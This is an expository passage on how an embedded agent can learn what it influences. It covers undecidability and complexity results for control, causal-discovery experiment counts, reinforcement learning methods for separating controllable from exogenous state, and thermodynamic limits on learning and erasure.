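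A system with a fixed number of variables can be this difficult because a single number can hold a text of any length. For example, multiplying 2 by 100 and adding 12 appends the digits 12, giving 212. Matrices can do this, so the lever can in effect build texts of unlimited length. Emil Post proved in 1946 that a puzzle about such texts is undecidable. The puzzle is to decide, given a finite set of pairs of words, whether one can line up some of the pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first words spell the same text as the second words.

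Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved undecidability for systems with 49 variables, and later results on mortality lower this number. Their 2000 survey reports that mortality is undecidable for two 27 × 27 matrices. With one more variable for the lever, 28 are enough. *On the Mortality Problem* (Bell, Potapov and Semukhin, 2019) lists six 3 × 3 matrices among the undecidable cases. Combining them gives two 18 × 18 matrices, which lowers the number to 19.

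The original figure for getting from one given state to another was 22 variables. In *On undecidability bounds for matrix decision problems*, Bell and Potapov obtained a related result for piecewise linear systems with 12 variables and two intervals. The problem can be undecidable even for a single fixed system. Hava Siegelmann and Sontag showed that for a particular matrix, about 1,000 × 1,000, no algorithm can determine which starting states ever reach zero if every value is cut off at 0 and 1.

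All these results require unlimited precision and no limit on the number of moves. If the robot can measure and set each variable to only ten digits, the system has finitely many states and the question is decidable. If the number of moves is limited, the robot can try every sequence of lever positions, although Blondel and Tsitsiklis note that this version of the mortality problem is still NP-hard. For a physical agent, the undecidability results are therefore mainly a reason not to expect a simple formula like Kalman's for systems only slightly more complicated than linear ones.

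### Choosing where to act

*Minimal Controllability Problems* (Olshevsky, 2013) contains a well-known proof that it is computationally hard to find the fewest variables an engineer must affect directly to control a whole linear system. This is a question about how to design a system, whereas an embedded agent usually wants to know what its existing actuators can do. In a linear system, the agent can use Kalman's test to check quickly whether those actuators control the whole system.

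Olshevsky's problem is hard because the value of acting on one variable depends on which others are chosen. A linear system typically has weighted sums of its variables that evolve independently. An input can't influence a sum if it doesn't act on any of the variables in it. If all the sums evolve at different rates, the engineer needs a set of variables that includes at least one from each sum. In Olshevsky's example, the sums involve variables {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. No single variable appears in all of them, but any two of the three variables are enough. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general.

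An engineer can still get reasonably close to the minimum. A simple method repeatedly adds the variable that most increases the rank of Kalman's matrix. It uses at most a constant times log n as many variables as necessary, where n is the number of variables in the system. No fast method can do much better in the worst case unless P equals NP. But *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports that on random networks with up to 100 nodes, the simple method needed only one variable in over 99% of cases and never more than two.

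Reaching one target state never takes more variables than reaching every state, but finding the smallest set for one target is much harder, even approximately. Ballotta and colleagues explain that the robot's target may be a combination of just a few columns of a large matrix, and no fast method reliably finds those columns. They add that even the slightest improvement on affecting every variable is intractable. This overstates the theorem they cite, which does not rule out a fast method that uses at most √n times as many variables as necessary.

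### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A problem can be NP-hard because of a few strange cases while the rest are easy. Blondel and Tsitsiklis stress in their survey that people routinely solve many NP-hard problems in practice, exactly or approximately. Satisfiability is NP-hard, for example, but the solvers that chip designers use to check their circuits often handle formulas with millions of variables.

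Such programs usually rule out many settings at once instead of trying them one by one. A typical solver tries "A up", works out what follows, then does the same with "B down", and so on. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds out which choices caused it and adds a condition that excludes that combination. For instance, if "A up and B down" is impossible, the solver can skip a quarter of all settings, or about 3 × 10²⁹ of them with 100 switches. This works best when contradictions depend on just a few choices.

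The question is also easier when the wiring branches like a tree, with every switch and component feeding only one other component. The robot can start at the switches and work towards the lamp, noting whether each component can be on and whether it can be off. A component that needs both inputs on can be on if each input can be on, and off if either can be off. With 1,000 components, this takes about 1,000 steps. Akutsu and colleagues likewise found a fast method for tree-shaped Boolean networks.

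The method fails if one switch feeds two branches, because one branch may need it up and the other down. But if only ten switches are shared, the robot can repeat the calculation for each of their 1,024 settings. That takes about a million steps, or a millisecond at a billion steps per second, even if the building has hundreds of other switches.

Planning also becomes easier when parts of the world don't affect one another. Suppose a gambler chooses which of 20 slot machines to play at each step, and each machine has ten possible states. Together they have 10²⁰ states. John Gittins discovered a method for the case where a machine changes only when somebody plays it. The gambler computes a score for each state of each machine, at most 200 in all, and always plays the machine whose current state has the highest score. If the machines also change while nobody is playing them, the problem is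 PSPACE-hard.

Electricians have to be able to understand and repair the wiring of an ordinary building, so probably most switches affect a few nearby lamps and few circuits depend on one another. A robot with the diagram could therefore expect to work out most of what its switches influence, even though no known fast method works for every possible building.

Structure helps only if the robot's method can use it. A person can see immediately, by counting, that 101 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 100 holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for a basic form of the reasoning in satisfiability solvers, the number of steps needed to show this grows exponentially with the number of holes.

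People create other hard cases on purpose. Suppose the safe has an electronic lock that stores only a scrambled version of the code. The lock scrambles whatever the robot types in and opens if the result matches. A robot with the lock's complete diagram can check any one code instantly. But good scrambling methods have no known shortcut for working backwards, and trying every 100-bit code would take the robot 4 × 10¹³ years. If the manufacturer guarantees that a working code exists, the robot knows that it can influence the door, though not how to open it. Without that guarantee, the stored value might not match any code, and the robot might never find out whether the keypad can open the door.

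## Finding controllable variables by experiment

A robot without a wiring diagram has to find out what its actions do by trying them. It can flip a switch and see what changes. This takes a second for a lamp that always responds to its own switch, but other effects are much harder to find.

### What a robot can miss

Suppose a lamp lights only if five particular switches out of 100 are up. A robot that puts up one switch at a time, and puts each back down before trying the next, will never see the lamp light and may conclude that none of the switches affects it. Setting all 100 switches at random works better, because all five are up in about one try out of 32. But if the lamp also needs 25 other switches to be down, random settings light it only about once in a billion tries.

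Delays also make it hard to tell which action caused a change. A switch may start a boiler that warms an office an hour later. If the robot acts once per second, it will have taken about 3,600 other actions by then, and any of them could be the cause.

Some effects of a robot's actions never reach its sensors. For example, a robot can't find out by experiment which switch works a lamp in a locked room unless the lamp affects something the robot can observe, such as the electricity meter.

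A robot can also conclude that it influences something when it doesn't. Suppose it flips a switch at eight every morning, which is also when the caretaker turns on the radio. The robot then records the radio coming on every time it flips the switch. To test whether the switch matters, the robot can toss a coin each morning to decide whether to flip it. Nothing that affects the radio also affects the coin, so if the radio plays just as often on the days when the robot leaves the switch alone, the switch probably has no effect on the radio. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended this method, called randomisation, in the 1930s.

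### Counting the trials

A safe with k digits has 10^k possible codes. If the robot learns from each failed trial only that the code is wrong, it may need 10^k trials to open the door, and about half as many on average. At ten seconds per trial, a four-digit safe takes up to 28 hours and a ten-digit safe up to about 3,200 years. If all codes are equally likely, no order of trying them is faster on average.

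The robot needs far fewer trials if it gets feedback along the way. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the robot can find the digits one at a time, with at most ten tries for each. The ten-digit safe then takes at most 100 tries, or about 17 minutes.

When chance plays a part, the robot has to compare frequencies. Suppose a faulty lamp is lit about half the time anyway, and putting a switch up raises the probability by e. The robot observes the lamp n times with the switch up and n times with it down. Even if the switch does nothing, luck will typically make the two frequencies differ by about 1/√(2n). To tell a real difference of e from luck, the robot could make n large enough for this typical difference to be e/4, which gives n = 8/e². If it then concludes that the switch matters whenever the observed difference is more than e/2, it will be wrong about 2% of the time.

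For e = 0.1, the robot needs 800 trials with the switch in each position. For e = 0.01 it needs 80,000, and for e = 0.001 it needs 8 million. If a difference of one in a million counts as influence, the robot needs 16 trillion trials across both positions, which would take about 500,000 years at one per second. No number of trials can show that the difference is exactly zero, only that it is probably smaller than some amount.

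The 1/e² rule applies when the probability is not close to 0 or 1. If the robot knows that the lamp never lights with the switch down, a single flash with the switch up proves that the switch influences the lamp, and the robot can expect a flash after about 1/e trials.

The robot can check many variables in the same trials. With a million variables and a 2% error rate, it would get about 20,000 false alarms, but with eight times as many trials it would probably get none. Checking more variables therefore requires relatively few extra trials, though it takes more memory and energy, while detecting smaller effects requires many more trials.

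### What experiments on a closed box can establish

A button might do nothing for the first thousand presses and open a trapdoor on the next one. More generally, Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any closed box and any finite series of experiments on it, there is another box that would give exactly the same responses but behave differently in some further experiment. The other box only needs to count the steps and change its behaviour once the original experiments are over.

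However, a box that stays quiet for a thousand presses and then opens a trapdoor needs more than a thousand internal states, because it has to count the presses. If the robot knows that the box has at most a thousand states, it can stop after a thousand presses. Moore showed that finite experiments can establish how a box behaves if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and the box can get from any state to any other.

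The number of experiments can still be enormous. Suppose the box has two buttons and at most n states, and the robot can reset it. If two such boxes ever behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2n presses reveals the difference, so the robot can learn the box's behaviour completely by trying every sequence of 2n − 1 presses. There are about 500,000 such sequences for ten states and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 50. No method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because the box may be a combination lock that gives no feedback until it opens after one particular sequence of n − 1 presses.

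Even an agent that knows exactly how a box behaves can't tell from this whether it contains relays or a microchip. The difference doesn't matter for influence, which depends only on behaviour.

Experiments can also destroy the information they are meant to find. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes another theorem of Moore's, that for some boxes no experiment can determine which state the box started in, even though every pair of its states can be told apart by some experiment. For example, suppose a box has a hidden setting of 1, 2 or 3. The left button flashes a lamp if the setting is 2, the right button flashes it if the setting is 3, and either button then resets the setting to 1. If the robot presses the left button and sees no flash, the setting was 1 or 3, and the robot can no longer find out which. But it knows the setting is now 1. Moore proved that if every pair of a box's states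 can be told apart, some experiment always determines which state the box ends up in, and the robot needs only that state to plan its next action.

### How many experiments a list of variables takes

If the robot has a list of N variables and can set any of them, it can work out which variables directly affect which others in few experiments. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012, first presented in 2005) calculate how many. An experiment, in their sense, is a choice of which variables to randomise, followed by as many trials as it takes to see which variables depend on one another.

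Two of the variables might be the temperatures of a boiler and a radiator. If the robot randomises the boiler's temperature and the radiator's follows, the boiler affects the radiator. If the radiator's doesn't follow, the radiator might still affect the boiler, but the robot wouldn't see this effect because randomising the boiler's temperature overrides whatever normally sets it. The robot can find out by observing both temperatures without randomising either. If they are still related after it accounts for the other variables, the radiator must directly affect the boiler. The robot can't learn how the two affect each other by randomising both at once.

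So for every pair of variables, the robot needs an experiment that randomises one and not the other. If it randomises one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and in the worst case no such strategy can use fewer. If it can randomise several at once, it can number the variables in binary. With eight variables, the numbers run from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them and not the other. The full set also includes a fourth experiment, in which the robot only watches.

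In general this takes log₂ N + 1 experiments, rounded down, and Eberhardt and colleagues prove that in the worst case no smaller number is enough. For a robot that can randomise at most k variables at once, with k below N/2, they give the number as (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k. The savings are large:

| Variables | One at a time | At most 16 at a time | Any number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 191 | 11 |
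| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 196,607 | 21 |

These results depend on strong assumptions. Unlisted variables must not affect two listed ones, as a caretaker might. There must be no feedback, such as a thermostat that both responds to the room temperature and changes it. The way the robot collects its data must not favour certain cases. The data must show exactly the dependencies that the causal structure implies, so two effects must not cancel out, as they may when a switch turns on a heater and also opens a window, leaving the room at the same temperature. For cases with hidden common causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments are enough, or 2 log₂ N if the robot can randomise several variables at once.

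An embedded agent can directly set only a few variables, such as the positions of the switches it can reach. It can find out which listed variables those switches influence with a single experiment, in which it randomises all the switches at once and looks for variables that depend on any combination of them. But the experiment may need a huge number of trials, because a particular combination of 50 two-position switches comes up only about once in 10¹⁵ trials. The agent will also miss any influence that exists only in circumstances that don't occur during the experiment, such as a power cut.

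### Separating what an agent controls from the background

A robot with a camera starts with millions of pixels rather than a list of variables, and most of those pixels may show things it can't affect, such as clouds, passers-by or a television. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed methods for separating these from the parts of the input that depend on the agent's actions.

In 2012 Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling gave programs that play Atari games a way to recognise which part of the screen they controlled, an ability they called contingency awareness, after a term from psychology. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) addressed a related problem, in which an agent's rewards depend partly on exogenous variables, meaning those its actions don't affect. Suppose a robot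 earns points for keeping a room bright, but sunlight also adds points. Passing clouds then make it harder to notice that a lamp helps. If clouds cause nine tenths of the variation in the score, removing their contribution cuts the number of trials needed to detect the lamp's effect by a factor of about ten. Dietterich and colleagues developed two algorithms for finding exogenous variables and report that removing them can make learning much faster.

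The model behind much of the later work comes from Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. They divide the state of the world into an endogenous part s, which the agent's actions a can change, and an exogenous part ξ. The probability of the next state is a product:

P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(ξ′ | ξ)

In one example, an agent walks along a path beside a pond. Its position is endogenous, while the ducks and the ripples are exogenous. The agent sees only images, but each image contains enough information to determine the agent's position.

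The division requires that the agent must not affect the ducks at all, and the ducks must not affect where the agent can go. If a duck flies off when the agent approaches, it no longer counts as exogenous. In a chaotic world, where a wave of the arm soon changes the path of almost every air molecule in the room, very little may be exogenous. The model is then useful only as an approximation that ignores effects too small or too scrambled to matter.

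### Guessing the action from its effects

One way to find the endogenous part, meaning the part the agent can influence, is to train an inverse model, a program that takes two images and predicts what the agent did between them. Training doesn't push the program to track things the agent can't influence, such as the ducks, because they don't help it predict the action.

But it may also throw away information about things the agent controls. Suppose a robot moves left or right around a ring-shaped corridor with 99 numbered rooms. To guess the robot's last move, the program needs only the remainder when each room number is divided by three, because a move to the right always raises the remainder by one (or takes it from 2 to 0). The program could therefore treat rooms 1, 4 and 7 as the same place.

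Looking further ahead corrects this. After three steps, the robot may be three rooms to the right or three rooms to the left, and the remainder is the same in both cases. The program needs more information about the robot's position to guess the first of the three moves.

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), applies this idea to whole sequences of actions. The robot has to start every attempt from the same state. It runs randomly chosen sequences of the same length and trains a classifier to predict, from the final image, which sequence it ran. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they lead to the same state, so the robot drops one. It then extends the remaining sequences by one action and repeats. The number of attempts grows with the square of the number of endogenous states and doesn't depend directly on how much happens in the background.

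Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated lock that requires the right choice among ten actions at each of up to 40 steps. At 40 steps, a random sequence would earn the full reward once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. PPE solved the lock at every length they tried, while none of five other methods succeeded beyond ten steps. This is consistent with the calculation for the safe because the simulated lock is like the safe that clicks, with each image showing whether the robot's choices so far have been right.

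PPE needs a fixed starting state, which few real robots can return to at will. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, removed this requirement with an algorithm called AC-State. It uses the current image and one from k steps later to predict the first action taken between them, with as few distinct states as it can use without making the predictions worse. They tested it on a real robot arm with nine positions, while a television, flashing lights and people walking past changed the background. After six hours and 14,000 samples, AC-State had identified all nine positions and ignored the background changes. An inverse model that used only images one step apart treated three of the positions as one.

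The proof for AC-State assumes that the robot's choice of actions doesn't depend on anything exogenous. A robot that always moves its arm left when the news comes on would violate this assumption, because the program could then use the television to guess the action. This is the same mistake as with the caretaker's radio, and choosing actions at random prevents it here too. But random actions can explore poorly. In a maze where a third of all actions sent the agent back to the start, random movement reached no more than a quarter of the places, while Lamb and colleagues' agent covered the whole maze by heading for places it had rarely visited.

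### Counterexamples

The proof for AC-State also contains a mistake, which Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) identified in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that the program never needs to look more than D steps ahead, where D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart.

One of the counterexamples has only four states. Suppose they are rooms with one-way doors. From the hall, the robot can go left into the study or right into the kitchen. The study leads only to the pantry, and both the pantry and the kitchen lead only back to the hall. The shortest route between any two rooms takes at most three steps, as from the kitchen to the pantry, so D = 3.

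Only the choice in the hall matters, so the program has to guess which way the robot turned there. One step after the turn, the robot is in the study or the kitchen. After two steps, it is in the pantry or back in the hall. After three steps, it is in the hall if it went left, and in the study or the kitchen if it went right. Within these three steps, the pantry and the kitchen are never both possible after the same number of steps, so the program can treat them as one room without making worse guesses. After four steps it would need to tell them apart, because a robot in the kitchen must have first gone left and a robot in the pantry must have first gone right.

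Levine and colleagues prove that if looking any finite number of steps ahead is enough, then looking 2D² + D steps ahead is enough. In some worlds, no number is enough. For example, a robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step can never reach a black square and a white square from the same starting point in the same number of steps. The program may therefore confuse the two squares however far ahead it looks.

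Their repaired algorithm, ACDF, adds a second task, predicting the next state from the present state and the action. With unlimited data and a long enough lookahead, this guarantees a correct answer even in worlds like the chessboard. In a simulated maze of that kind, ACDF succeeded in 19 of 20 training runs and AC-State in one. In an ordinary maze, both succeeded every time. Levine and colleagues call AC-State's failures edge cases, since it should work as claimed if the agent can stay put in even one state.

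### An algorithm for an agent with one life

The guarantees for AC-State and ACDF say nothing about how much data the agent needs. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory*, give an algorithm called STEEL that comes with such a number and never resets the world. This suits an embedded agent, which has only one history to learn from. The algorithm builds a map that shows where each action leads from each endogenous state:

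1. The robot chooses a sequence of actions that is certain to lead off the known part of the map, wherever on it the robot starts. At first the map is empty, so any action will do.
2. It repeats this sequence over and over. The endogenous part has finitely many states and changes deterministically, so the robot eventually goes round in a loop.
3. It works out how long the loop is by trying the longest possible length first. For each length, it collects the images that would show one particular state and trains a classifier to separate them from images of the rest of the loop. If the length is too long, some of the other images show the same state, and no classifier can separate them.
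4. It compares the states in the loop with one another and with those already on the map. If no classifier can separate two sets of images, they show the same state. The robot then adds whatever is new to the map.
5. It repeats these steps until the map has no gaps. Then it visits every state again to collect more images, and uses them to train a final classifier that recognises each state.

The robot has to leave enough time between the images it compares. If it took one set during the news and another during a football match, a classifier could separate them by what was on the television, even if the robot's arm was in the same position in both. So the robot needs to know roughly how long it takes for the background to stop depending on its earlier state.

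The robot also needs to know an upper limit on the number of endogenous states, as in Moore's theorem, because otherwise it couldn't know which loop length to try first. If these and some further assumptions hold, the map is completely correct with any chosen probability below 1. The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of endogenous states and doesn't depend on the number of background states. Since the robot can reach every state on the map from every other, a correct map also gives it known control of its endogenous state.

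In tests, STEEL found the correct map every time. It needed about 10 million steps to learn a lock with 40 states, hidden among 512 flickering bits, although random actions would open the lock only about once in 10¹² tries. A maze with 68 positions took 41 million steps, more than a year at one step per second. Earlier methods had learned the same maze in 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but without a guarantee. The tests were fairly easy in one respect, because a single bit of each observation was enough to recognise each state.

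A more serious limitation is that the number of endogenous states can be huge. A robot that controls 50 separate lamps faces 2⁵⁰ joint states, too many even for a method whose steps grow only in proportion to the number of states. If the observation already consists of d separate variables, of which the agent controls k, an algorithm called ExoRL can find those k. Levine and colleagues report that the data it needs grows with a power of 2ᵏ but only with a power of log d, so adding a background variable increases the data requirement much less than adding a controllable one.

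The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also rules out irreversible actions. A robot that falls down the stairs and breaks can't go back and finish its map, so it would need some other way to learn which actions to avoid.

### Work in 2026

Recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) lets exogenous events affect the endogenous part, as when customers' demand (exogenous) affects the stock on a shop's shelves (endogenous). It examines whether such an agent needs to explore at all. A shop that also counts the customers it turns away doesn't need to experiment with its orders to learn about demand, because it learns equally fast whatever it orders. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) similarly starts with variables already divided into controllable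 and uncontrollable ones, and gives two algorithms that use this division to learn faster. Both papers cover what an agent can do once it has the division, not how it could discover the division from images.

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) applies Efroni and colleagues' model to programs that learn from videos without any record of the actions taken. Such a program has to infer the actions as well as their effects. It can't choose the actions in the video at random, so it finds it much harder to distinguish the agent's movements from those of a passer-by.

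The proofs for AC-State, ACDF and STEEL all assume finitely many endogenous states, but a real robot's joints move continuously. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains a one-step inverse model for continuous states and actions, and allows actions to have partly random effects. None of the earlier guarantees covers this combination, and the paper cites them only as motivation for its design.

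## The energy cost of learning and computing what one can influence

A robot that experiments for years collects more data than it can keep. It eventually has to overwrite old records, and under Landauer's bound, erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Long calculations also overwrite memory, usually at every step. Energy could therefore limit how much a robot can find out about its own influence, even if it had plenty of time.

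### Measuring, storing and erasing

Suppose the robot looks at a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, records the result in a one-bit memory, and later resets the memory to use it again. Physicists have long disagreed about which of these steps must require energy. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) recounts that Leo Szilard thought it was the measurement, and Léon Brillouin argued the same in 1951. Charles Bennett later described a measurement that takes no work, which left resetting the memory as the step that requires energy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) disputes this conclusion.

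According to Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, the answer depends on how the memory is built. Let H be the entropy of the recorded result and I the mutual information between the record and the lamp, both in bits. Let ΔF be the average change in the memory's free energy (the energy available for work) when it stores a result. Then the work that each step takes is at least:

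- measurement: ΔF − kT ln 2 × (H − I)
- erasure: kT ln 2 × H − ΔF
- both together: kT ln 2 × I

Their example is a memory that consists of one particle in a box with a partition. The particle is on the left for "off" and on the right for "on", and a reset puts it back on the left. If the compartments are the same size, the measurement requires no net work, even when it moves the particle from left to right. To reset the memory without looking at it, the robot removes the partition and pushes the particle into the left half, which takes kT ln 2 of work.

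Suppose the left compartment takes up four fifths of the box. Recording "on" means squeezing the particle into a quarter of its former space, which takes kT ln 4 of work. The lamp is on half the time, so a measurement takes kT ln 2 on average. Erasure now takes no net work on average. Sliding the partition to the middle yields about 0.22 kT, and after removing it, the robot uses the same amount to push the particle back into four fifths of the box. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer's memory cell, which took less than kT ln 2 to erase, was asymmetric in a similar way. Such asymmetry reduces the work needed for erasure but not for the whole cycle.

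The minimum energy for the cycle depends only on how much information the record contains about the lamp. If the camera shows the wrong state one time in ten, the record contains 0.53 bits of information about the lamp, so the minimum is 0.53 kT ln 2, even though the memory holds a full bit.

The robot can also recover the energy. If it knows which half of a box a molecule is in, it can put a piston in the other half and let the molecule push it, which yields up to kT ln 2 of work. Sagawa and Ueda show that, in general, information can increase the work the robot extracts by at most kT ln 2 per bit. Getting and erasing the information takes at least this much energy, so the second law of thermodynamics holds for the robot and the box together.

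### Remembering what no longer helps

A robot that keeps the wrong things in its memory wastes energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, studied a system that responds to a changing signal, as a memory might follow the state of a lamp. Each time the signal changes, the average work wasted is

kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

where I_mem is the number of bits that the memory shares with the present signal, and I_pred is the number it shares with the next one. The difference is information about the present that doesn't help to predict what comes next.

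For example, suppose the memory holds a perfect copy of the lamp's state. If the lamp is on or off at random at every step, the copy contains one bit about the present and none about the next step, so each step wastes kT ln 2 of energy. If the lamp stays as it is nine times out of ten, the copy shares 0.53 bits with the next state and each step wastes 0.47 kT ln 2, and if the lamp never changes, each step wastes no energy.

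The waste arises because the signal sets the energy of each memory state. While the lamp is lit, the memory state for "lit" has low energy. When the lamp goes out, the signal does work on the memory by raising the energy of that state. Much of that work is lost. More is lost as the memory adjusts to the new signal, so adding up the differences over many steps gives only a lower limit on the total. Still and colleagues also use this total to strengthen Landauer's bound. A system that erases information while carrying useless memory must release kT ln 2 of heat for each erased bit and the same amount for each useless bit.

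Garner (2021), in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, reaches a similar conclusion for devices that write patterns instead of following them. Such a device wastes energy in proportion to the information about the past that it stores, never uses for the rest of the pattern and eventually has to discard. For example, a device that writes random coin tosses wastes kT ln 2 per toss if it always stores the last one, but avoids this waste if it stores nothing. Garner proves that a suitable choice of memory can bring the wasted energy down to zero for any pattern of the kind he considers.

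### When the agent's actions matter

The formula of Still and colleagues assumes that the system has no effect on the signal, so it doesn't apply to a robot that operates the lamp. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that good prediction can then waste energy.

In their model, the agent and its environment take turns writing on the same small register. The agent reads a symbol S, its percept, and replaces it with another symbol A, its action. The environment turns the action into the next percept. If M is the agent's memory, the most work the agent can extract per round, averaged over many rounds, is

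H(A | M) − H(S | M)

in units of kT ln 2. The first term is how uncertain the action is to someone who knows only the agent's memory, and the second is how uncertain the percept is. The agent gains work by replacing a symbol it can predict with one it cannot, because randomising a symbol allows heat from the surroundings to do work. The work capacity of an environment is the highest rate that any agent with a finite memory could reach or approach. It is never negative, and with two symbols it is at most one unit per round.

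If actions have no effect on percepts, an agent can extract more energy by predicting its percepts. In one example, a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. An agent without memory can extract 0.08 units of energy per round, while one that remembers the last percept can extract ⅓.

The result is different if percepts depend on actions. Suppose that action 0 always produces percept 0, while action 1 produces either percept with equal probability. An agent without memory that chooses action 0 about 71% of the time extracts 0.27 units of work per round, which is the work capacity. To predict its percepts as well as possible, an agent would have to remember which action it had just taken. But then there is no uncertainty about its action given its memory, so the first term is zero and the agent can't extract any work.

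To learn what its actions do, an agent has to remember them at least until it sees the results. In an environment like this one, it therefore extracts less work than it could if it forgot them sooner. The loss is small, at most kT ln 2 for each action with two options. The comparison assumes that the agent starts with a complete description of its environment in a part of its memory that never changes. An agent that still has to find out what it influences has no such description, and Fiderer and colleagues do not include the energy needed to acquire one.

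### The heat given off by learning

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, calculate what it costs to acquire information in a simple case. A model neuron has to learn the right yes-or-no answer to each of a fixed set of inputs by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of an input counts. Thermal noise constantly jostles the weights, and learning pushes them towards useful values. Goldt and Seifert prove that

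total information learnt ≤ sum over all weights of (ΔS + Q/kT)

Here ΔS is the increase in a weight's entropy and Q is the heat the weight gives off. All quantities are in natural units, where one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69. The information learnt is the mutual information between the neuron's answers and the correct ones, summed over the inputs.

Slower learning gives off less heat. In their example of one weight that learns one answer, with a learning rate of 4, a sudden push gives off 8 kT. Spreading the push over ten times the weight's natural settling time reduces this to 1.4 kT, and spreading it over a hundred times reduces it to 0.16 kT. The last figure is less than kT ln 2, although the neuron has learnt most of a bit. This is possible because the weight's entropy has increased. The weight started near zero, and now it may be pushed up or down depending on the answer.

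The entropy of a finite memory can't keep increasing. If a robot keeps reusing its weights, their entropy change ΔS averages zero, so the robot must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it learns. Real learning rules may be less efficient than this limit allows. Goldt and Seifert studied Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, in a neuron with very many inputs to learn. It never reached the limit, however slowly the weights changed.

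Their proof covers learning without feedback, with the right answers fixed in advance, so it applies better to a robot that only watches or runs a fixed series of experiments than to one that uses each result to choose the next experiment.

Takahashi and Hayashi extend this bound into a budget for learning and control together. For an agent that returns to the same overall condition after every episode, they expect that, roughly,

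bits learnt + bits of control used ≤ Q / (kT ln 2)

They measure control with empowerment. The limit at room temperature is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. They call the budget a "conceptual yardstick" and do not claim that it holds without further assumptions.

This caution is justified. The limit on learning follows from an inequality like Goldt and Seifert's, if its assumptions hold. For control, Takahashi and Hayashi argue only that fixing the state of a noisy world takes work and that kT ln 2 per bit is a natural scale for it. They don't prove that this work must be added to the energy needed for learning. A budget in bits also doesn't determine which bits the agent gets. With one bit, the robot could learn which of two switches works the lamp, or which half of the room a molecule was in a minute ago.

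Their worked example compares two language models from the Pythia series, with 410 million and one billion parameters, trained on the same text. Training the larger one took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, and it can compress a billion tokens (pieces of text) into about 450 million fewer bits. This comes to 0.1 bits per joule, more than 10²¹ times below the limit. But the result depends on how much text one chooses to count, because the saving grows with the amount of text. With ten billion tokens, the same training would give one bit per joule, although the model would know no more than before. Such figures can rank systems tested in the same way, but they don't measure how much a model has learnt about the world.

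### What a watt pays for

At Landauer's bound, one watt could power 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures a second. A robot that tracked a million yes-or-no variables and rewrote the whole list every second would need only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. Erasing one bit after each of the 16 trillion trials needed to detect an influence of one in a million would take a total of 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules.

By contrast, a complete record of the air molecules in the ten-metre room described earlier, at one moment, takes about 33 bits per molecule, or 2.3 × 10²⁹ bits in total. Erasing it once releases at least 660 million joules of heat, about as much as burning 20 litres of petrol. If this heat stayed in the room, it would warm the air by more than 2,000 degrees, and the robot would need a new record because the molecules' motion would have changed.

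A single record would also be out of date almost immediately, since each molecule collides about five billion times a second. If the robot replaced the whole record that often, it would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, nearly 20 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It might need less power if it calculated part of the new state from the old one, but chaos limits how much this can help.

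Energy limits hardly restrict an agent interested in lamps, doors and people, but they rule out tracking every molecule in a room.

### The energy of an exhaustive search

Calculation can cost far more than storage. When a robot knows no shortcut for finding out what a switch influences, it may have to try every setting of the others. Suppose it erases one bit per setting, for instance by overwriting the result of the last test:

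| Unknown switches | Settings | Energy at Landauer's bound | Time at a billion settings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ joules | 13 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁹ joules | 4 × 10¹³ years |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 4.6 × 10³⁹ joules | 5 × 10⁴³ years |

The energy for 100 switches is about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which a household might use in a few months. For 200 switches it is as much as the Sun gives off in 380,000 years. Cooling the robot to 3 kelvin would reduce this a hundredfold, to 3,800 years of the Sun's output.

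This argument physically rules out a robot ever completing the search only if every setting requires an erasure. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid these erasures by keeping a record of each step so that it can undo the step later. Once the computer has the answer, it copies the answer into blank memory and runs the calculation backwards. Each backward step restores what was there before, so this clears all the intermediate results without erasing them.

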